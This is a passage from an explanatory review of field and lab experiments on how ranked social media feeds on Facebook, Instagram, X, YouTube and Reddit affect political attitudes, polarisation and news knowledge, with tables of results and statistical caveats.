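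Real recommenders don't usually show this runaway effect. When Haroon and colleagues had test accounts keep following YouTube's recommendations, the average slant of the videos moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for the most left-wing accounts and from 0.77 to 0.79 for the most right-wing, on a scale from −1 to 1. But ranking can still add to a slant. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) cites research on Facebook in which the political separation of audiences increased at every step, from what the algorithm selected to what users engaged with. Duskin and colleagues describe a study of browsing during the 2020 election in which changes to Facebook's ranking reduced visits to low-quality sources. If ranking only reflected users' tastes, those visits should have stayed about the same.

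The disagreement is partly about what counts as a choice. *Democracy Needs Reach* (2026) argues that following an account is a deliberate act, whereas treating viewing time as a request for similar videos relies on a questionable assumption. Users could in principle correct the recommender, but *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) notes that few use the controls for limiting unwanted content, because the controls are hard to use and don't always work. Platforms also influence whom users follow by suggesting accounts. In earlier work by Duskin's team, following Twitter's suggestions produced less politically uniform networks than following people whom one's contacts had retweeted.

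An experiment can separate the two readings by changing the recommendations while leaving people free to choose. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in all. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose each later video from four recommendations. Some people saw three recommendations that took the same side as the video they had just watched, while others saw an even split. In the last experiment, the researchers assigned each person a sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme.

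The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, so taste alone did not determine what they saw. But Liu and colleagues detected no polarising effect on participants' attitudes. The first video did affect the views of moderates, which suggests that the surveys could detect some changes. Participants watched for only 15 to 30 minutes, and the researchers say that longer exposure, or more susceptible viewers, might produce different effects.

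## Field experiments that switched ranking on or off

Participants in Liu and colleagues' experiment spent at most half an hour on a copy of YouTube. Two other teams changed people's everyday feeds for weeks and then surveyed those users' political views. On Facebook and Instagram in 2020, replacing ranked feeds with chronological ones had no measurable effect on attitudes. On X in 2023, giving people a ranked feed made some of their opinions more conservative, but taking it away from other users had no comparable effect.

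### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues ran the earlier experiment with Meta and reported it in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior...* (2023). About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), a summary from Princeton SPIA, the lead author's public affairs school. Participants had accepted an invitation at the top of their feeds in August 2020. From 24 September to 23 December, a random group on each platform saw the newest posts first, while a control group kept the usual ranked feed.

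Meta paid for the research but could not censor the findings. The project asked Michael Wagner to assess its rigour. He called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*).

On Facebook, the chronological feed raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by about 69% and the share about politics by about 15%, but cut the share of uncivil content by almost half. Facebook's ranking had therefore lowered the share from untrustworthy sources and nearly doubled the uncivil share. Iyer also reports that content from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of the feed, and content from sources on the other side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. Both shares fell by about a tenth, so on average ranking had not favoured users' own side over the other.

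Princeton SPIA reports that political and untrustworthy content increased on Instagram too, but Iyer says the changes in untrustworthy and uncivil content there were not statistically significant.

People also spent much less time on both platforms. Iyer's figure of a 73% fall in daily time is probably a mistake, because the same primer gives 73% as the *extra* time that the control group in a companion experiment spent on Facebook compared with the average US user. Some of the lost time went to competitors. Over the three months, people on the chronological feed spent 2.19 more hours on TikTok (about 1.5 minutes a day) and 5.63 more on YouTube (about 4 minutes a day).

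Guess and colleagues had predicted that the chronological feed would reduce polarisation, political knowledge and political participation. They found no significant change in affective polarisation, polarisation over policy issues, knowledge of the election and recent news, or turnout. People engaged less with political posts on Facebook but were no less likely to sign petitions or attend rallies.

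### What the null result rules out

A null result is more informative when we know how large an effect the experiment could have missed. Cunningham, in *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, puts the effect on affective polarisation below 0.03 standard deviations in both this experiment and Meta's companion experiments on reshares and like-minded sources. By comparison, affective polarisation in the United States has grown by 1.1 standard deviations in 40 years.

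Cunningham, a former economist at Facebook and Twitter, argues that social media's total effect could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments would measure, because they changed one person's feed for a short time and left the feeds of friends and family unchanged. Twenty times 0.03 is 0.6, about half of the national rise. But the multiplier is a rough guess. Cunningham also doubts that social media caused most of the rise, because polarisation had been growing for 20 years before social media existed and other countries have not seen a similar increase.

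Several of the researchers expected a null result to depend on the setting. Joshua Tucker, a project leader, says in Marketplace's *Virality, algorithms and echo chambers* that a two-year study might have produced a different result from a three-month one. He says a study in a quieter period might have too, because during a presidential election people also hear about politics from television, radio, friends and other platforms. Neil Malhotra tells Savchuk (2023), in *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*, that political attitudes are slow to change. He and the other researchers also note that increasing exposure to some kinds of content could have a stronger effect than reducing it.

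Tech Policy Press's *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* argues that a chronological feed is a poor baseline for judging Facebook's ranking unless we know which posts were available to it. A feed containing only friends' original posts, newest first, would probably behave very differently from the one in the experiment.

In the experiment, removing Facebook's ranking for three months in late 2020 did not measurably change the attitudes of existing users. Meta drew a broader conclusion than this result supports. Nick Clegg, then its president for global affairs, said there was little evidence that key features of its platforms alone cause harmful polarisation or have any meaningful impact on key political attitudes, according to Fortune (2023).

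### Meta's emergency measures

Even that claim applies to an unusual version of Facebook's ranking. Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the ranked feed during the experiment, as Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024). Meta designed the changes to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election, when false claims of voter fraud were spreading. The control group's feed therefore changed partway through the study.

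Bagchi and colleagues analysed a separate Meta dataset covering over a thousand news sources. They found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views was about 24% lower between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021 than in the surrounding months. Guess and colleagues had reported that these outlets' share was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological feed (equivalently, 69% higher in the chronological feed). A considerable part of that difference may therefore have come from temporary measures rather than from Facebook's normal ranking.

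The size of this effect can be roughly estimated. On a scale where the chronological feed's untrustworthy share is 100, the ranked feed's is about 59. The emergency period covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days. A 24% cut on those days would lower the three-month average by about 13%, so without the measures the ranked figure would have been about 68. If the cut had applied on all 91 days, the figure without the measures would have been about 78. On these assumptions, Facebook's normal ranking still reduced the untrustworthy share, but by between a fifth and a third instead of two fifths.

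The calculation treats two different definitions of untrustworthy content as interchangeable. Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news outlets, whereas Guess and colleagues counted any post by a user with two or more reports. The 24% fall comes from a comparison over time, not from random assignment. If election falsehoods surged in those months, the measures may have had a larger effect than the figure suggests.

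In reply, Guess and colleagues agreed that readers should not apply their results to rankings used at other times, but maintained that their overall conclusions stood. They noted that they had already warned in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, Wagner told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely, while Meta told the editor it had been forthcoming. In *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, critics objected that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the measures.

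The objection is strongest against the finding on untrustworthy content. It is less clear how far it applies to attitudes, because Bagchi and colleagues did not measure them. The emergency ranking may have been less polarising than the normal one, and if so, the experiment underestimated the effect of normal ranking. But a related Meta experiment cut exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% without any measurable effect on numerous outcomes (*Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*). A 24% change in such content is therefore unlikely to explain the null result by itself.

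Outsiders still can't check most of this, because Meta has not published when it made most of the 63 changes or what effects they had. Guess and colleagues had registered their plans in advance, but platforms don't register changes to their rankings. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could in principle improve its ranking while researchers are studying it.

### X in 2023: four groups of users

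Gauthier and colleagues worked without X's cooperation. In July 2023 they recruited US users through the polling company YouGov, admitting only people who used X at least several times a month. They randomly assigned each person to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid $2.50 to those who used their assigned feed and returned for a final survey. On average, the 4,965 people who finished spent seven weeks in the study.

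Unlike Guess and colleagues, they could test switching in both directions, because X already let users choose. Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. Randomly assigning people to either feed therefore created four groups. The table shows each group's answers in the final survey. The first row of answers is an average score out of 100%, and the others are shares of people.

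| | Chronological throughout | Chronological, then ranked | Ranked throughout | Ranked, then chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 626 | 580 | 1,918 | 1,841 |
| Gives priority to Republican issues | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considers the investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Lacks a positive view of Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
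| Uses X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |

Among people who began on the chronological feed, switching ranking on raised the priority given to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime by 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7). It also raised the share who considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable by 5.5 points (0.8 to 10.2), and the share without a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, by 7.4 points (1.8 to 13.0).

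Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current news into one index. Ranking moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21), enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Ranking also raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (0.03 to 0.25).

Switching ranking off had no comparable effect. The same index moved by only 0.017, if anything in the conservative direction. This estimate is more precise than the one for switching on, because three times as many people began on the ranked feed. The published figures imply an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. If switching off had fully reversed the effect of switching on, the index would have moved by about −0.12, far outside that range. The asymmetry is therefore unlikely to be due only to too few participants.

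Switching ranking on or off had no measurable effect on affective polarisation or party identification, so people can become more worried about immigration in seven weeks without changing party or liking the other side less. On a combined measure, the estimates were −0.004 standard deviations for switching on and 0.002 for switching off.

Opinions seem to have changed mainly among Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. Gauthier and colleagues think the evidence strongly suggests this pattern, but say the sample is too small to test differences between groups reliably.

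### What X's ranking promoted

To see what had changed in the feeds, Gauthier and colleagues offered participants a browser extension that copied the first 100 posts from both their ranked and chronological feeds. In the first survey, 784 people ran it, and in the second, 599. A language model then labelled each post's political leaning and the kind of account it came from.

| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
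|---|---|---|
| Any political content | 46.5% | 50.2% |
| Conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Posts by political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts by news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts by entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Average likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 |

Ranking increased the ratio of conservative to liberal posts by a factor of only 1.14, and liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by almost two to one. It changed the mix of accounts much more. For every five posts by news organisations, the chronological feeds contained four by activists and the ranked feeds contained twelve. Ranking therefore favoured activists over news organisations by a factor of three, the same selection ratio as in the earlier examples, although those compared sides of a question and this compares kinds of author.

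Ranking cut posts from liberal and conservative news organisations by similar proportions, 56% and 59%. Roland Hodler, one of the researchers, called it "shocking" that the algorithm promoted simplistic statements by activists over high-quality journalism (University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026)). The labels distinguish activists from news organisations but don't measure the quality of their posts, which can vary within either group.

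The conservative share of political posts rose from 5.4% to 9.3% in Democrats' feeds and from 52.4% to 54.2% in everyone else's. The relative increase was much greater for Democrats, but their opinions hardly changed. If opinions simply followed the proportions in the feed, Democrats' opinions should have changed more than everyone else's. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that Republicans and Independents were more receptive to conservative messages. Particular posts or the loss of news coverage may also have mattered more than the overall balance of the feed.

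### Why following might make the effect last

According to PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, the researchers suspected that first exposure to a ranked feed changes people's behaviour in ways that switching it off later would not undo. They proposed that the ranked feed shows people posts by accounts they don't follow, including some conservative activists, and that people then follow some of these accounts. Because a chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, the activists' posts would keep appearing after the user leaves the ranked feed.

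The researchers had lists of followed accounts for 2,387 participants. Among those who began on the chronological feed, 11.7% of people who switched to ranking followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of people who stayed. Switching ranking on increased how much people followed conservative activists by 0.18 standard deviations (0.05 to 0.32), but did not significantly change how much they followed liberal accounts or news outlets. Switching ranking off did not significantly change the kinds of account people followed.

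These new follows changed what people would have seen on returning to a chronological feed. The share of posts by conservative accounts in that feed was 9.0 percentage points higher for people who had switched to ranking than for people who had never switched (2.6 to 15.5). This difference did not exist before the experiment, which makes it more likely that the ranked feed caused it.

A simplified example with numbers close to these shows how the asymmetry could arise. Suppose conservative accounts supply 15 of every 100 posts in a user's chronological feed. Switching to ranking adds three posts directly. The user then follows some of the promoted accounts, which adds another nine, for a total of 27. Switching ranking off removes only the first three, leaving 24, which is much closer to 27 than to 15.

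The table of answers fits this account. After seven weeks, people who had switched to ranking gave similar answers to those who had used it all along. For example, 40.9% of the first group and 41.0% of the second lacked a positive view of Zelensky. But researchers did not randomly assign people to the second group, so the two populations may have differed in other ways and the match could be a coincidence.

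Experiments that take people off a platform altogether provide another test, because they remove followed accounts as well as the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation, and another in which leaving it before the 2020 election reduced reported net votes for Trump, though the second effect did not meet the study's own threshold for significance. Both results are consistent with the mechanism, but they also have other possible explanations, since people who leave a platform lose everything on it and spend the time on something else.

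Nobody in the experiment switched ranking on and then off again, so the researchers inferred persistence by comparing different people. The share of people following any conservative account rose by 3.7 points, which is less than some of the changes in opinion. New follows might still explain most of the persistence if people who already followed conservative accounts added more of them. Persuaded people may also keep their new opinions for a while, whatever their feeds contain.

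### Objections to the X result

The people who began on the chronological feed had chosen it, which makes them unusual. They were somewhat older than the others, more likely to be white and more likely to have a college degree (63%, compared with 56%). They also used X more often and were more likely to use it for serious news. Random assignment within this group allows an unbiased estimate of how ranking affected them, but it can't show that ranking would affect other people in the same way.

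The asymmetry might also arise because the two kinds of user react differently to any change in their feeds. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to match the other's age, education and similar characteristics, and the results held. They acknowledge that they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control.

Some participants did not keep to their assigned feed. Of the people who ran the extension, 89% were on the assigned feed at the time, and 85% of the whole sample said they had complied always or most of the time. People on the wrong feed make the groups more alike, so the experiment should underestimate the effect. People who had to switch feeds were also slightly more likely to drop out (22.7%, compared with 20.9%), but the researchers' checks suggest that selective dropout did not produce the results.

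Several findings are fairly close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, which is a P value below 0.05. The P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if ranking had no effect. It was 0.023 for policy priorities and 0.022 for the Trump investigations, and a study with many outcomes can produce a few such results by chance. The combined index reduces this concern because it tests the policy and news questions together, with a P value of 0.004. The evidence that ranking had some effect is therefore stronger than the evidence for the size of any single effect. Even for the index, the confidence interval includes effects as small as 0.04 standard deviations.

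Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) collected comments from four outside researchers, who all considered the study rigorous. Ramón Salaverría, a professor of journalism, valued the study's independence from X but warned against extending the result to other networks. Celia Díaz Catalán, a researcher at the Complutense University of Madrid, noted that X's algorithm changes constantly and that the results could be different today. X has rebuilt its recommender since 2023. The philosopher Belén Laspra stressed that ranking changed specific attitudes and did not convert people to another party.

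Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist, told Science Media Centre Spain that ranking by engagement may have shifted opinions as a by-product, by amplifying narratives that were already prominent and happened to be conservative. That is plausible, but the experiment tested X's whole ranked feed, including any rules unrelated to predicted engagement. In 2023, for instance, the code boosted posts by paying subscribers, so the conservative tilt may have depended partly on who subscribed.

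### Can both experiments be right?

The experiments conflict less than they appear to. Guess and colleagues switched ranking off for Facebook users who were already used to it and found no effect on attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues did the same on X and also found none. They did find an effect when they switched ranking on for people who had avoided it, which nobody tested on Facebook. If early exposure to ranking changes whom people follow or what they believe, and those changes last, that would explain why switching it on had an effect and switching it off did not.

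The teams also emphasised different outcomes, though both measured affective polarisation and neither found an effect on it. A measure of the distance between parties can also miss a change in opinion. If Democrats and Republicans both moved to the right by the same small amount, their average opinion would change but the distance between them would not.

Persistence may not be the whole explanation, because the two rankings had different effects on feeds. Facebook's ranking reduced the share of political content, while X's increased it and cut posts by news organisations by more than half. Facebook also showed people less politics overall. Iyer reports that posts linking to political news made up 3.9% of what US adults saw there around the election, whereas about half of the posts in the X feeds were political. The X figure includes all kinds of political posts, so the two are not strictly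 comparable, but the gap is very large.

The timing differed as well. In late 2020, people were getting political information from many sources, and Meta was using emergency measures to restrain its ranking. The X experiment ran in the summer of 2023, more than a year before the next presidential election, when changing someone's feed might have affected a larger share of the political news they saw. To separate persistence from these differences, researchers could give new users of one platform either a ranked or a chronological feed from their first day, then switch half of each group after several months.

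### Changing one feed or everyone's

Both experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people and left nearly everyone else's the same. On Facebook, people in the chronological group still saw posts that friends had found through ranked feeds. Milli and colleagues add that such experiments can't detect whether ranking affects attitudes by changing what people post.

In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) used a simulation to estimate what would happen if a whole platform switched its ranking method. They fitted a two-stage model to retweets of prominent Italian politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022. The first stage determines whose posts each user sees, based on what similar users retweeted and how often each account posts. The second determines whether the user retweets those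 posts, based on the user's behaviour in the previous month.

In the simulation, giving everyone a chronological feed spread users' attention over more accounts and increased the overlap between different groups' audiences. This happened in every month studied, with a modest drop in engagement. A community could therefore become less divided into separate audiences even if no individual's survey answers changed.

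The model's errors limit what it can show. Pisani and colleagues found that it made the debate look more segregated than it was. It also assumes that users never retweet an account they did not retweet the month before, so it leaves out the discovery of new accounts, which matters most in Gauthier and colleagues' explanation. The model represents retweets, not opinions, and treats what politicians and news outlets post as fixed.

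### Changed opinions and accurate beliefs

Most outcomes in these experiments have no correct answer. Someone who comes to rank immigration above health care has not necessarily made a factual mistake, and neither has someone who comes to think less of Zelensky, although people may form that opinion partly from factual claims about the war.

The X result therefore has at least two possible explanations. Participants may have seen more posts about crime, treated them as a representative sample and overestimated how common crime is. Or they may have kept the same estimate of crime but been persuaded by activists' arguments about its importance. Only the first explanation would involve selection neglect, and Gauthier and colleagues did not report participants' estimates of quantities such as the crime rate.

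Guess and colleagues came closer to measuring accuracy by testing what people knew about the election and recent news. The chronological feed made no significant difference to what they knew, even though it contained more untrustworthy content. But people can know that an event happened without knowing how typical it is. A Facebook user could correctly recall that a doctor died after a vaccination and still greatly overestimate the vaccine's risk. Detecting that error would require asking people how often such deaths occur and comparing their answers with the medical evidence.

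## Field experiments that changed what the feed promotes

Switching ranking off changes many things about a feed at once, and the effects can cancel out. On Facebook in 2020, the chronological feed contained more content from untrustworthy sources but only about half as much uncivil content as the ranked feed. If the increase in untrustworthy content made people more hostile towards the other party and the drop in uncivil content made them less hostile, a survey might show no change in hostility.

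Researchers can avoid this problem by changing how much people see of one kind of post and leaving most of the feed alone. If attitudes stay the same, that is evidence about that kind of post in particular, and if they change, a platform knows what to adjust. However, these experiments test only part of the case against engagement ranking, because they can show that hostile posts make people more hostile but not that ranking is the reason people see so many of them.

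### Reshares and like-minded sources on Facebook

Meta and its academic partners ran two experiments on what the feed promotes over the same three months as the chronological feed experiment. *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes one with about 23,000 participants, which removed every reshared post from the feeds of a randomly chosen group. Reshares carry posts far beyond their authors' followers, and critics blame them for spreading falsehoods.

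Without reshares, people saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources. They also spent about 5% less time on Facebook than the control group, judging by figures reported by Iyer.

The researchers had expected less polarisation, but found no significant change in it or in any other political attitude they measured. Participants' knowledge of the news, however, got worse. Guess told Princeton SPIA that reshares promote some misinformation, but that more of them come from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. Removing them all therefore took away more good information than bad. The loss of knowledge was clear among the participants, who used Facebook more than most people, but not after the researchers weighted the results to represent Facebook's users in general, so it is less certain for that wider group.

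In the other experiment, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues reduced how much people saw from sources that shared their politics (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023). A Facebook model scored each user from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and each page or group got the average score of its audience. Facebook then pushed down all content from like-minded friends, pages and groups, political or not, for a random half of the participants. The final sample contained 23,377 people.

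| Share of what people saw | Control group | Fewer like-minded sources |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Sources on the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Sources on neither side | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Uncivil content | 3.15% | 2.81% |
| Sources that repeatedly posted misinformation | 0.76% | 0.55% |

Content from sources on neither side replaced more than half of what was lost. People also became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw, which partly offset the change.

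None of the eight main measures of attitudes changed detectably, including affective polarisation, how extreme people's views were, and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 or more on any of the measures. They also looked for effects in particular groups, such as strong partisans and people with little political knowledge, but none of the 272 estimates was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

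Nyhan and colleagues give much the same explanations as the researchers who ran the chronological feed experiment, and add that political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw. For ethical reasons, they tested only reducing like-minded content, although increasing it might have had a stronger effect.

Another Meta experiment, with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, removed political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen participants for six weeks before the election. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation or turnout. Most of the presidential advertisements had targeted people who already supported the candidate, so they may have reached few people whose views they could change.

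### Moving hostile posts on X

Nyhan and colleagues sorted posts by source and did not measure their slant, so they treated a like-minded friend's angry attack on the other party the same as that friend's holiday photos. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, sorted posts by their content. They ran their experiment on X in the summer of 2024 without the company's help, and it later appeared in *Science*.

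Participants installed a browser extension. When they opened their ranked feed, the extension intercepted the posts X had sent and passed them to the researchers' server, which reordered and returned them. This took about three seconds, including in the control groups. With this method, researchers can reorder only the posts the platform has already selected, because they never see the full pool of candidates. The extension also works in a desktop browser but not in a phone app.

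A language model identified the political posts and checked each one for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence, opposition to working across party lines and biased treatment of politically charged facts. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile. Before the intervention, hostile posts made up a third of the political posts and about a tenth of all posts that participants saw.

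Piccardi and colleagues ran two experiments, each with its own control group. In one, they moved hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, they added hostile posts from other participants' feeds that agreed with the participant's own politics. Both experiments lasted ten days, and the feeds stayed unaltered for the first three. The table compares each treated group with its control group. Warmth and anger are on scales from 0 to 100, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

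| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, the day after | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked within the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |

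Each next-day result is only just statistically significant. Together they are more convincing, because they come from different people and are in the two directions the researchers predicted. If hostile posts had no effect on warmth, the probability of two results at least this strong, both in the predicted direction, would be about 1 in 3,000. The size of the effect is very uncertain. The change in anger had disappeared by the final survey, so it was probably short-lived.

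When Gauthier and colleagues switched on X's ranking for real users in 2023, they found no measurable effect on affective polarisation. An effect might have been expected, because in Milli and colleagues' audit the hostile share of political tweets was about a fifth higher in ranked feeds than in chronological ones. That is close to the 23% increase that cooled feelings by two and a half degrees in this experiment. But a ranked feed changes many other things too, and Milli and colleagues defined hostility differently. Piccardi and colleagues also found that hostile posts got no more engagement than other political posts, although political posts as a whole got more than non-political ones. Engagement ranking may therefore promote hostile posts mainly because they are political.

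In their preprint, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts when people saw fewer hostile posts. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that, in the published version, these people spent slightly less time on the platform and liked fewer posts.

### Five alternative rankings on three platforms

Piccardi and colleagues tested one idea on one platform for a week. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of extension to test five rankings across Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. They chose three through a competition judged by academics and the other two themselves.

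- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as reasoning, compassion, curiosity and respect, as scored by classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** also moved down those containing insults, threats, fearmongering or moral outrage.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of posts, mostly with ones that contradicted expectations about liberals or conservatives. One of its examples is Texas producing more solar energy than California.
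- **Diverse Approval** replaced posts about politics and social issues with ones that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable and interesting.
- **Add News** inserted posts from credible news outlets and removed nothing.

The second ranking used a weighted sum, much as X does:

score = constructive qualities − ½ × divisive persuasion − ½ × toxicity

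Each term is an average of several classifiers' scores. The formula rewards a different kind of post than X's formula does, but neither has a term for whether a claim is true or typical. Classifiers can also measure the wrong thing. Stray and colleagues dropped their nuance classifier because it mostly measured comment length, and they did not systematically validate the model that predicted what both parties would like.

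The researchers approached more than 250,000 people. Of these, 17,095 installed the extension, and 9,386 completed at least one survey and kept the extension for at least a week. The control group had about 2,700 people, and each group with a new ranking had about 1,300 to 1,450. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey in January, by which time most had used the altered feeds for three to four months.

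The main measure, affective polarisation, combined how much more warmly people felt towards their own party than the other with how much more comfortable they would be having friends from it. Averaged over all five rankings, it fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.004 to 0.05. The gap in warmth alone fell by 1.5 degrees from an average of about 40, but that estimate is less precise and not significant at the 5% level. People also became slightly more trusting of others in general. Support for political violence, empathy for the other party, well-being and news knowledge did not change significantly.

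The table gives the separate results, with the first three columns in standard deviations. An asterisk marks a change that does not meet the 5% threshold. User experience combines answers to questions such as whether people had recently learned something useful on the platform or seen something that affected them badly.

| Ranking | Affective polarisation | User experience | News knowledge | Time on X (minutes per day) |
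|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015* | −0.025* | +0.041* | +0.15* |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 | −0.016* | −0.028* | +0.48 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020* | −0.064 | −0.019* | +0.36 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011* | −0.010* | −0.019* | −0.51 |
| Add News | −0.044 | −0.068 | −0.089* | +0.19* |

Estimated polarisation was lower under all five rankings than in the control group, which Stray and colleagues take as a sign that a fairly broad set of changes might work. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all five comparisons use the same control group. If that group happened to become slightly more polarised, all five rankings would look more effective. The study also had ten planned main outcomes. If the rankings affected none of them, there would still be roughly a one in five chance that at least one result would look as strong as the one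 for polarisation. The similar finding by Piccardi and colleagues makes chance a less likely explanation. The differences between the five rankings are too small to show which works best.

Pooled across the rankings, time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. People averaged about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook, three on X and two on Reddit, so each change was roughly a tenth or less. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform can reduce polarisation without necessarily losing engagement.

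The pooled figures for time are hard to interpret because they are almost identical to the results for the two Uprank Bridging rankings alone. On X, the five separate estimates average only about 0.13 minutes, compared with the pooled 0.32, and Diverse Approval reduced time there by half a minute. The increase on X may therefore depend on which ranking a platform chooses, but it does show that X's existing ranking did not maximise the time these users spent.

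### Adding credible news

Of these experiments, Add News came closest to giving people a more representative mix of information. The team selected 95 outlets that two rating services, NewsGuard and Ad Fontes, both considered reliable. A quarter of the posts came from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones. The ranking algorithm then added posts on subjects the user had seen before, up to a limit of 15% of the feed.

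Only one of the five rankings was designed mainly to improve knowledge, and it failed to do so. Its estimated effect on knowledge was negative, at −0.089, and the standard error makes a gain of more than about 0.04 unlikely. The ranking did reduce polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations, the largest estimated reduction of the five. Users had a slightly worse experience, perhaps because much of the news was unpleasant.

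There are several possible reasons why knowledge didn't improve. The survey showed people five recent political headlines, some altered to be false, and asked which events had happened. During a presidential election, many people would have heard about such events outside their feeds. The dose was also small, and it reached Facebook only on 21 October, about a week before the second survey began. Matching posts to users' interests may also have undone some of the political balance, because the system did not recheck the balance afterwards.

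A mix of reliable outlets does not necessarily give a representative sample of the evidence. Our World in Data's comparison showed that reliable newspapers cover dramatic causes of death far more than common ones. A feed could balance accurate news from left and right and still leave its reader with a poor idea of what people die of.

In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2021) invited Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets with different political leanings. Those who subscribed to outlets on the other side visited more such news sites and felt less negatively about the other party. Stray and colleagues put the reduction in polarisation at about 0.03 standard deviations, or just under one degree. Levy found no evidence that the outlets' leanings changed people's political opinions.

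In Levy's experiment, Facebook's ranking was less likely to show people posts from opposing outlets they had subscribed to than posts from outlets they agreed with. This is clearer evidence that the ranking selects by political side than the 2020 experiment with chronological feeds provided, where ranking raised the shares of like-minded and opposing sources about equally. However, Levy's comparison covered only news outlets to which people had just subscribed, and the ranking may have changed between the experiments.

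Levy, like Liu and colleagues, found it easier to change the information people saw than their political opinions. Liu and colleagues altered recommendations on a copy of YouTube, which changed what people watched but had no detectable polarising effect. Levy's participants used their own accounts and chose whether to follow the outlets, so the artificial setting of Liu and colleagues' study does not fully explain the lack of an effect on opinions.

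### Facts and feelings

Warmer feelings towards the other party do not imply more accurate beliefs. The table separates the two kinds of outcome.

| Change to the feed | Factual beliefs measured | Effect on factual beliefs | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reshares (Guess and colleagues) | Knowledge of recent news; how accurate various claims seemed | Knowledge fell among participants; accuracy ratings did not change | None detected |
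| Fewer like-minded sources (Nyhan and colleagues) | Belief in false claims, including some about the election | None detected | None detected |
| No political advertisements | Political knowledge | None detected | None detected |
| Fewer or more hostile posts (Piccardi and colleagues) | None reported | Not applicable | About two degrees warmer or colder towards the other party |
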